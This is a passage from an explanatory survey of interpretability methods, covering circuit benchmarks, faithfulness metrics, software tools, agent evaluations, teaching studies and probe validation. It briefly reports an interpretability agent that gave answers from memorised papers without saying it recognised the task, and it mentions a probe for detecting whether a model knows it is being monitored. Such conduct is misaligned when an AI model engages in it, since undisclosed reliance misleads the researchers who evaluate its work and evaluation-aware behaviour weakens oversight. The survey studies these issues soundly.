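| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Filtered edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The "filtered edges" entry drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data, then controls the balance of helpful and harmful edges. It did badly on multiple choice in Llama 3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain EAP (lower is better), so no method is best everywhere. Mueller and colleagues found EAP-IG the best on average among the established methods, and it is probably the right default. Plain EAP uses a cruder gradient and can do much worse. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, it had a CPR of 0.26, against 1.63 for EAP-IG (higher is better).

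Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because it was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

They also built a model whose true circuit for the name task is known. The best method on this model, a version of EAP-IG that varies the activations, had a 0.81 chance of ranking a random true edge above a random false one. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random edges, which scored 0.44. One artificial model is limited evidence, but these results suggest that even the better methods include some wrong edges.

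### Patching a single direction

The benchmark's second track tests how well methods locate the part of an activation that holds one variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that patching along them has the expected effect.

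Optimising a direction for its effect carries a risk. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but the preference for "Paris" would rise with it. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Patching only along the direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ gives

$$h + \bigl((h' - h)\cdot v\bigr)v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

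The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, which shifts the model towards "Paris". As a result, $v$ seems to store the landmark, although the model was using neither number to tell the landmarks apart. The patch has used real but irrelevant information to activate a normally dormant pathway.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and compares patches of single directions with patches of whole components on the name task. The same comparison works as a check in the toy example, where patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. A direction may be an illusion if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it.

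### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of heads and MLPs shows where a computation happens but not what each part represents. Attribution graphs use units that are easier to interpret, the features of transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

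As Barez and colleagues describe it, the Circuit Tracer method (2025) replaces a model's MLPs with such a transcoder and draws a graph of the features active on one prompt. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s\; r_t \cdot J_\ell\, w_s^{\ell}$$

where $z_s$ is the source's strength, $w_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ carries that vector through attention and the residual stream to the target, and $r_t$ is the direction the target reads. Suppose a feature has strength 3 and writes (1, 0) at one layer and (0, 2) at the next. The target reads along (0.5, 0.25), and both vectors arrive unchanged. The contributions are 1.5 and 1.5, so the edge weighs 3.

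*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature may represent the name and another sport, and together they may activate a feature for discussion of basketball.

The formula works because the method holds the attention patterns fixed and blocks gradients through the MLPs. The graph therefore doesn't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, and the raw graph usually has too many edges to read without pruning. The graph is best treated as a set of hypotheses to test by intervening in the original model.

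### Several circuits for one behaviour

Yavuz describes a test of this kind by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons chosen using an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", the character one step earlier in the reasoning. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The chosen neurons clearly mattered, but the test doesn't show whether all 18 were needed or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

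Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions with an intermediate step, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In Qwen3-1.7B, this changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Across the three models, the intermediate answer overtook the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Changing random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

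Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A few neurons were usually enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. Values copied from unrelated questions also lowered the right answer's score considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

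In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one explanation fit at every stage of an analysis. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with no errors, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the network perfectly under intervention.

These results show that a set of neurons can be sufficient to change an answer without being the mechanism behind it. They don't show that all circuits are arbitrary, since two subsets that each change an answer may be redundant parts of one mechanism, like the name movers and their backups.

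Checking the intermediate steps as well as the output should reduce the ambiguity. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) suggest translating the network's internal states into the symbols of the proposed algorithm and comparing them with the algorithm's own states at each step. They test the steps separately and in sequence, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time. So far they have applied the approach to small transformers trained on arithmetic and logic problems.

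### When the score depends on the test

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers have to replace everything outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices about how to do this, including whether to replace whole components or single edges, what values to use, and which token positions to change. The seven earlier papers they compared each made a different combination of these choices. They found that apparently minor changes could alter the scores considerably, and they conclude that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same replacement method.

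In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness score at least ranks circuits correctly in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then used new prompts to measure how often each circuit gave the right answer on one task and the full model's answer on the others. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts.

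Among circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained language models, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. These figures are for replacement values taken from other prompts, the most common choice. Most of the mistakes were small, and the preferred circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts, a gap that small may partly be noise. Some disagreement is also natural because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals.

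Zero ablation produced much more serious errors. Geng and colleagues randomly changed a published circuit for a task in which the model completes a range of years, then compared the resulting versions. Ranking them by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when ablation used values from other prompts, and 53.4% when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

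Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, in which replacing the signals a circuit receives from outside changes how its components behave. To test this, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 random sets per case, which made success easier, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough. Some of the inputs that researchers remove as background may therefore belong in the explanation.

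## Software, models and computing cost

The code that runs a neural network normally returns only its output. Researchers also have to read internal values while the network runs, and sometimes change them, to patch an activation or train a sparse autoencoder. Several free Python libraries let them do this, mostly for open models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

### Choosing by operation

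Captum is a standard choice for input attribution in PyTorch, and it also includes TCAV. Xplique offers attribution and concept methods, mainly for image classifiers built in TensorFlow.

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for text models with ten attribution methods and a complete procedure for discovering concepts. The procedure records activations at a chosen layer, learns concepts from them by matrix factorisation or with an SAE, labels the concepts and estimates how much each one affects the output. The version described in the paper did not yet include concept activation vectors, though they were planned, so it is better suited to finding concepts than to testing one the user already has in mind.

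Poché and colleagues illustrate the difference between attribution and concepts with an emotion classifier that makes mistakes even though the words highlighted by attribution look plausible. The discovered concepts suggest that the model doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness" well. This helps the user trace the mistakes to data sources that number the emotions differently.

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) compares several other libraries and the Neuronpedia website, based on the tools' documentation, across seven operations: recording activations, attributing a score to individual components, patching, attention analysis, steering, SAE analysis and probing. The table combines these results with the main uses of the other tools.

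| Tool | Built-in operations | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Input attribution, TCAV | PyTorch networks |
| Xplique | Input attribution, concept methods | Mainly TensorFlow image models |
| Interpreto | Input attribution, concept discovery | Hugging Face text models |
| TransformerLens | Recording, component attribution, patching, attention analysis | Over 50 families of open language models |
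| nnsight | Recording, patching | Any PyTorch network |
| nnterp | Recording, component attribution, patching, steering | Selected transformer families |
| pyvene | Recording, patching, steering, SAE analysis | Supported PyTorch models |
| SAELens | Recording, training and using SAEs | Mainly language models |
| Overcomplete | Learning dictionaries of many kinds | Works on recorded activations |
| Neuronpedia | Recording, steering, SAE analysis, probing | Models hosted on the site |
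| MURANO | All seven | Hugging Face transformers that nnterp supports |

If the table shows that a tool lacks an operation, it is often easy to add. Steering in nnsight, for example, takes one line of code that adds a vector to a layer's output. MURANO is the only tool with all seven operations, but its developers chose which operations to list and didn't compare how well each tool performs them.

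These libraries change quickly, so the date of the latest release is worth checking before starting. NNsight released version 0.8.4 in November 2026. TransformerLens reached version 3.0 in April, and the software package index depscope lists *transformer-lens* at version 3.1.0 and *sae-lens* at 6.43.0. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced new data on 9 November.

### Making an experiment repeatable

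MURANO builds on nnsight and nnterp and represents an experiment as a sequence of steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations and steering. Each step declares what it reads and what it produces, so the software can detect a missing input before running anything. Patching every attention head in GPT-2 small took 17 statements in MURANO and 35 in nnsight, not counting shared setup.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to repeat part of the study of how GPT-2 small chooses a name. The three name mover heads again had the strongest effects in favour of the right answer. Replacing the outputs of all three with their averages raised the logit difference slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, presumably because the backup heads took over.

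They also repeated a study of a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 2 13B. The steering effects were within 0.03 of the published values, but some probe accuracies differed by up to 10.5 percentage points. Newcomers may therefore get somewhat different numbers from a paper's without having made a mistake.

### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

A library can give users access to a model's internals either by rebuilding each model in its own code or by wrapping the original code and intercepting values as they pass through.

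Earlier versions of TransformerLens rebuilt models in one shared implementation, so the same analysis code worked on every supported architecture. But each new architecture took considerable work to add, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Bryce Meyer, who then maintained the library, said in an update on the funding site Manifund that it supported about 200 models.

nnsight wraps the original model, so it works with any PyTorch network, but the user has to know what each model's authors called its parts. The output of the first layer is `model.transformer.h[0].output` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers[0].output` in Llama 3.1. nnterp adds a common set of names on top of nnsight for the model families it supports.

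TransformerLens now wraps models as well. It keeps the Hugging Face version of each model and adds an adapter that translates its names into standard ones, so the first layer's output is `blocks.0.hook_out` in both models (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Someone still has to write an adapter for each architecture, but this takes much less work than rebuilding the model. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

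The change can affect results because, by default, the old version adjusted a model's weights on loading, which changed the activations but not the predictions. One adjustment made the numbers in each activation average zero. This doesn't affect GPT-2's predictions, because each layer subtracts the average anyway. But an activation of (3, 1) would become (1, −1), and its dot product with a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8) would fall from 2.6 to −0.2. The new version keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the adjustments, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. A probe or SAE trained on activations from one set of weights may therefore give wrong readings on activations from the other.

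### What fits on a free GPU

Memory usually limits how large a model can be studied. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model's weights take up 2 GB per billion parameters. The GPU in a free notebook service such as Google Colab typically has about 16 GB, and some of that has to hold activations.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 0.25 GB | A laptop or free notebook |
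| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | A free notebook |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | A larger GPU, or a free one with compressed weights |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | Several data-centre GPUs, or a remote service |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | A remote service |

Saved activations can use up the rest of the memory. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for 1,000 passages of 100 tokens take about 0.46 GB for one layer and 12 GB for all 26, so it makes sense to record only the layers an experiment needs.

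Computing time is rarely a problem for small experiments. Poché and colleagues report that an attribution typically requires 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds. Discovering concepts took minutes in small runs on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, but training a large SAE can take hours. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can produce attribution graphs for small models on Colab.

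Barez and colleagues have released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey.

### Using dictionaries that others have trained

Notebook users usually download an SAE instead of training one. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and SAELens can load them. An SAE only works with the model and layer it was trained for, so the available SAEs often determine which model a newcomer can study. Hugging Face also hosts ready-made Jacobian lenses for specific models.

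Downloading a trained SAE avoids the work of training one, but users still have to search for a workable steering strength. In a typical example, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran six sentences containing "California" through Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE, then ranked eight latents by how active they were on that word. They chose the first latent whose three most strongly promoted output tokens were all versions of "California" and added its direction at layer 20 while the model answered four unrelated prompts. At a strength of 420, two of the answers contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four just repeated "California" or "Sacramento".

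Neuronpedia needs no GPU or installation. According to its *Introduction*, visitors can search SAE latents, test them on their own text, steer models and create attribution graphs. The site also has the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and data on more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. It is probably the easiest place to start, but users who want to run a new kind of intervention will soon need code.

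*Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes the now-public software that runs these tools. The software gives access to the same 34 kinds of internal value in every supported architecture. In the project's own benchmarks, it processed over 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's standard software on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. A single Jacobian lens run was about seven times as fast. This speed matters mainly to people who host large models or monitor them continuously.

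### Remote access, and models that stay closed

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) uses its own computers to run experiments on models too large for researchers to download. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. A researcher writes an experiment in nnsight, tests it on a small model, and adds `remote=True` to run it on a large one. Access requires a free key, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers who only need patching can use PatchLens, which requires just a browser.

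Outside researchers can use these methods only on models whose weights have been released. The developers of the strongest models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, do not release the weights, so outsiders can't train probes on those models' activations or patch the activations. They can still change the prompt and compare the outputs, as in occlusion. Published findings about the internals of these models come mostly from their developers, such as Anthropic's studies of Claude with natural language autoencoders. Outsiders can try the same method on an open model, which tests the method but not what Anthropic found in Claude.

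### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps, now carry out many of these experiments. NNsight provides instructions for two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Nous Research has a similar guide for SAELens, with a checklist that includes how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Lin expects most people to use Neuronpedia's software through an agent, and Larson is developing a tool that has Claude draft new adapters for TransformerLens.

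Agents make experiments easier to run, but someone still has to judge the agents' conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. In each round, the agent examined the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, then grouped components with similar functions.

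The researchers tested the agent on six published circuit analyses. Another model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to a description in the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one step. The matching task was also easy in places, since one circuit had only two groups of components and a random match would be right about half the time.

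### Why agreement with a paper can mislead

Some disagreements came from problems with the published answer. An earlier study described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 new passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks for a reasonable conclusion.

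Agreement can also be misleading, because the agent may already know the paper. When asked about the name circuit in GPT-2 small, Claude listed specific heads and their functions without running any experiments. Its prior knowledge would have been easy to miss during the analysis, because it never mentioned recognising the task and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

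To find out whether the agent used its results, they mixed the real data with a shuffled copy:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its performance. If it were only reciting the paper, its accuracy should stay the same even when $\alpha$ is close to 1. The noise made little difference when $\alpha$ was below 0.7, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the right name in each of ten prompts. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the right name keeps at least 0.36, while false peaks of about 0.54 fall on random words. An agent could still find the pattern by comparing the prompts, so it could be using the evidence, relying on memory or doing both.

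Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, giving one the other's weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change serves as the distance between the heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

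If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, the score is 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The measure can therefore be used to show that the agent did better than chance, but the experts' low scores suggest that the published groups are not very distinct, or that swapping weights is a crude test of function.

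The score also doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about each group, so calling the name movers "punctuation heads" would not have changed it. A more direct check would be to ask the agent to predict the result of an intervention it hasn't run, on prompts that don't appear in any paper.

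## What a notebook exercise can establish

Many newcomers first try these methods in a class, using a prewritten notebook. Pastor and colleagues taught a typical class in August 2025 at KDD, a data-mining conference. They spent 15 minutes of the three-hour tutorial on the limits of input attribution, 75 on concept-based methods, 75 on mechanistic methods and 15 on discussion. The concept-based session covered training a concept bottleneck model, exploring a label-free one and computing TCAV scores. The mechanistic session introduced sparse autoencoders, then used Discover-then-Name to name their latents and SAeUron to steer a model with them.

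Participants needed to know some Python and PyTorch but didn't have to install anything. According to Pastor and colleagues, each notebook contains step-by-step explanations, starter code, and cells that evaluate and plot the results. Each session covers three methods, which leaves about 25 minutes for each, including the explanation. A realistic sparse autoencoder takes hours to train, so an exercise this short has to use a very small or pretrained one.

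In a semester-long course at Northeastern University (2026), teams studied how language models represent a concept from a field outside computer science. Each team included a doctoral student from that field, one or more computing students and a mentor. Students ran a logit lens notebook in the first week. In *Week 1*, Bau (2026) presents such exploratory experiments as a way to find out whether a question is feasible before running larger ones. Students spent later weeks repeating experiments, checking conclusions with other methods and writing a paper. In *Week 0*, Bau Lab tells students that a carefully validated negative result also counts as success.

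ECAI's half-day tutorial *Explaining Vision and Language Models* (2025) fell between the two. It was about as short as the KDD tutorial, but it invited participants to bring their own problems to the discussion.

### What a prepared example leaves out

Teachers of short classes tend to use small models, because free GPUs have little memory, and clean datasets, because nobody has time to repair labels. They also tend to choose examples they know will work. Lincroft and colleagues, who built the browser tool PatchLens, check every prompt in their guided exercises in advance. They explain that a patch that leaves the output unchanged is informative to a researcher, but a beginner can't tell that result from one caused by a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

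This is sensible teaching, but it hides how often a method fails. If a technique gives a readable result on only one prompt in five, a teacher who tries 20 prompts has a 99% chance of finding at least one good example. The class sees only the successes. A successful exercise shows that the code runs and that the method can work, but it gives almost no information about how well the method will work on a new model or question.

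### Thirteen philosophers and a logit lens

The PatchLens studies are useful because they show what beginners did with their own questions. In the first, 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research worked through a logit lens notebook on Llama-3.1-8B and then explored something that interested them. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

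One student looked for gender stereotypes with a prompt that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, then ended with "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. That would require dozens of occupations, the same pairs in reverse order, and a rule for what counts as a stereotype, chosen before looking at the results.

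Other students had similar trouble. They could ask questions and write single prompts, but struggled to design an experiment that covered many cases. One produced more graphs than there was time to read. Programming was also an obstacle. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heat maps, the usual way to display logit lens results. Several said they trusted the method because of their conversations with the instructors rather than its output.

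The students wanted to change the model's internal states as well as read them, so Lincroft and colleagues added activation patching to PatchLens. They tested the first complete version on ten philosophy graduate students from a later year, who had two hours and a worksheet. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The mean was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. With so few people, the score is mainly evidence that the tool had problems. In response, the team moved the instructions into the tool and fixed a bug that gave misleading results when a prompt ended in a space.

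### A comparison with 61 beginners

The third study randomly assigned 61 people without formal AI training to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a small language model. After a guided session, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
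|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The difference of 1.22 correct answers has a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 answers, and would often miss a smaller one. Lincroft and colleagues therefore claim neither that one tool taught more nor that the two were equally good. Participants took no test beforehand, so the study can't show how much anyone learned.

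They attribute the inconclusive result partly to the test. One question used the word "weights", which PatchLens never taught, and leaving that question out reduced the gap to 0.91. The objection to that question is fair, but the Transformer Explainer group still scored higher in every version of the analysis. The PatchLens group also rated its own understanding slightly higher despite scoring lower, which is a reason for caution about treating people's confidence after using such a tool as evidence of understanding.

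Participants were not asked what a patching result means, so the study does not show whether beginners can interpret the experiments that PatchLens lets them run.

The difference in prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while nearly all the prompts Transformer Explainer users tried extended its default sentence. Many of the PatchLens prompts reused a form from the tutorial with new content. For example, one exercise used a prompt asking the model to recall a favourite colour that had never been stated, and a participant changed the colour to a kind of pet. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kinds of question to ask. But part of the difference comes from the instructions, because the PatchLens exercises also suggested that users try a prompt of their own, and the tool displays nothing until someone runs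 one.

Mental demand was the only survey measure on which the groups clearly differed. PatchLens users more often described trouble with the controls, and Transformer Explainer users with technical terms. An easier interface would remove some of these difficulties, but it wouldn't give the philosophy students the experimental design they lacked.

### One result to check

Suppose a student studies a farm-animal classifier that labels 40 of 200 horse photographs as cows. The student collects 50 photographs with grass and 50 without, uses them to compute a concept activation vector (CAV) at a late layer, and gives each horse photograph a grass score, the projection of its activation onto the CAV. A randomly chosen mislabelled horse scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 85% of the time. The student concludes that the model mistakes these horses for cows because of the grass.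 The numbers are invented.

### A random control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ is the result for the trained network and $T_b$ is the result for random copy $b$ out of $B$, then

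$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where # counts the copies that do at least as well. With 20 copies, the student gets $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$ if none of them reaches 85%. If two do, $p$ is 0.14. A low value rules out the conclusion that training produced the result when any network with this design would have given it.

Impressive findings can fail this control. The paper's probes for positive and negative film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies. A probe can probably pick out words such as "terrible" even in a random network, so this result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Random copies of the animal classifier may likewise preserve information about the colour green. If probes on those copies do as well as probes on the trained network, grass might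 still cause the errors, but the 85% is not evidence of anything the network learned.

A student who searches for a latent instead of choosing a concept needs a further control, because about 410 of 8,192 latents would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The student can repeatedly shuffle which horses count as mislabelled, rerun the whole search each time and record the best score. If the original best score is no higher than the shuffled ones, chance is enough to explain it.

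### A simple baseline

The next comparison is with a method that doesn't use the network, such as measuring how green each photograph is. If greenness separates the two groups of horses 84% of the time, the CAV has added almost nothing, because the student could have found the pattern without the network's internal states.

For language models, the baseline can be the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether the small model Pythia-160M represents where places are. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Later layers improved on this only slightly, though the last ones did clearly better than randomised layers, which lowered the figure to about 38%. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the later layers with information that was already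 in the embeddings.

Another baseline is to remove a single suspected cue. The Effective Altruism Forum post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* describes a probe meant to detect whether a model was aware of being monitored. The probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.00. Removing one tag from the prompt lowered this to 0.50, which is chance, while removing a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed it, so the probe was detecting the tag. The student could run the same test by recolouring the grass brown and, as a control, recolouring an equally large area elsewhere in the photograph.

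### New seeds

So far the student has one CAV from one set of images. Its direction depends on both the grass photographs and the comparison images, so the student should repeat the analysis with new sets of both, perhaps ten times. To check a latent, the student should train a second sparse autoencoder from a different random start. The range of results matters more than the best one. If the score stays between 81% and 87%, the student can rule out a lucky draw, but if it sometimes falls to 55%, the first result was probably luck.

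Repeating the analysis on one classifier supports a claim only about that classifier. To claim that this kind of training teaches models to associate grass with cows, the student would also have to retrain the classifier.

### Held-out inputs

Ten CAVs can also agree on the wrong concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed CAVs for 148 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 photographs with each object and 50 without it. Every CAV separated its training images perfectly. Because each activation contains so many numbers and there were only 100 images per CAV, accuracy on the training images doesn't show whether a probe has found the concept.

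Accuracy on new images was also misleading. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected photographs that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, then trained a second probe to recognise them. The second probe was trained without any examples of the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probe. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object. Some of the misclassified photographs may have shown similar-looking objects, such as a cow instead of a horse, so the background may not explain all of the overlap.

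The student therefore needs new photographs that show either grass or its usual surroundings but not both, such as artificial turf in a sports hall and a beach under a blue sky. A grass direction should score high on the turf and low on the beach. If it does the opposite, it represents something closer to "outdoors". Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes gives a similar example for text, in which a probe for "France" may have learned to detect "Paris" and needs testing on sentences that mention only one of them.

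The student also needs new photographs of horses, with the layer and direction fixed in advance. Otherwise, the student could adjust the analysis until it fits the first 40 and wrongly conclude that the CAV explains the errors.

### An intervention

Suppose the model again mislabels 40 of 200 new horses, and the grass score still separates the mislabeled horses from the others. Even then, the network might represent grass without using it to choose a label.

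To find out, the student removes the grass direction from the activations of the 40 mislabelled horses and lets the rest of the network run. The model now labels 24 of them correctly, whereas subtracting random vectors of the same length corrects only two on average. This rules out the conclusion that the information is present but unused, at least for those 24.

The other 16 are ambiguous, because grass may be one of several cues that are each enough to produce the error. In the smallest example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. But if A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, while the explanation that includes only B predicts 0.

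In the horse example, B might be a fence. The student can add the grass direction to the activations for correctly labelled images of horses on sand with no fence nearby. If the model then labels some of them "cow", adding grass can produce the error, even though removing it doesn't always correct it. The student can say that grass contributes to these mistakes, but not that it is their only cause.

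### A check for side effects

Any change that makes the model less likely to answer "cow" will correct some mislabelled horses. *Case Study*, an assessment of probing classifiers, examines whether changing a direction affects only the behaviour linked to the intended concept, a property it calls specificity. The table gives the number of correct labels before and after the removal for two possible outcomes.

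| Photographs | Before | After, outcome 1 | After, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mislabelled horses | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 100 cows on grass | 96 | 88 | 60 |
| 100 cows away from grass | 80 | 79 | 45 |
| 100 sheep | 90 | 90 | 91 |

In both outcomes, the model stops misclassifying 24 horses. In the first, it recognises cows away from grass almost as well as before, as expected if the direction represents grass. It does slightly worse on cows on grass because it has lost a useful cue. In the second, the model misses many cows even where there is no grass to remove, so the direction probably represents cows themselves. Without this check, the student could conclude that removing grass fixed the errors when the change had only weakened the model's ability to recognise cows.

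With the first outcome, the student can claim that in this classifier, removing a direction that tracks grass corrects 24 of 40 new cases in which the model labels a horse as a cow, and has little effect on how it classifies cows away from grass. The claim applies to one layer and one source of photographs, and 16 errors remain unexplained. It is much narrower than the student's first conclusion, but someone else could disprove it by repeating the test and getting a different result.

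Few of these checks need much computing. Twenty random copies of a small classifier take minutes to run, and new samples can reuse stored activations. Most of the work is finding photographs of turf and beaches and deciding beforehand what results would count against the idea. A three-hour class could probably work through most of the sequence for one direction if it dropped several of the other methods. Participants would then practise experimental design, which the philosophy students found hardest.
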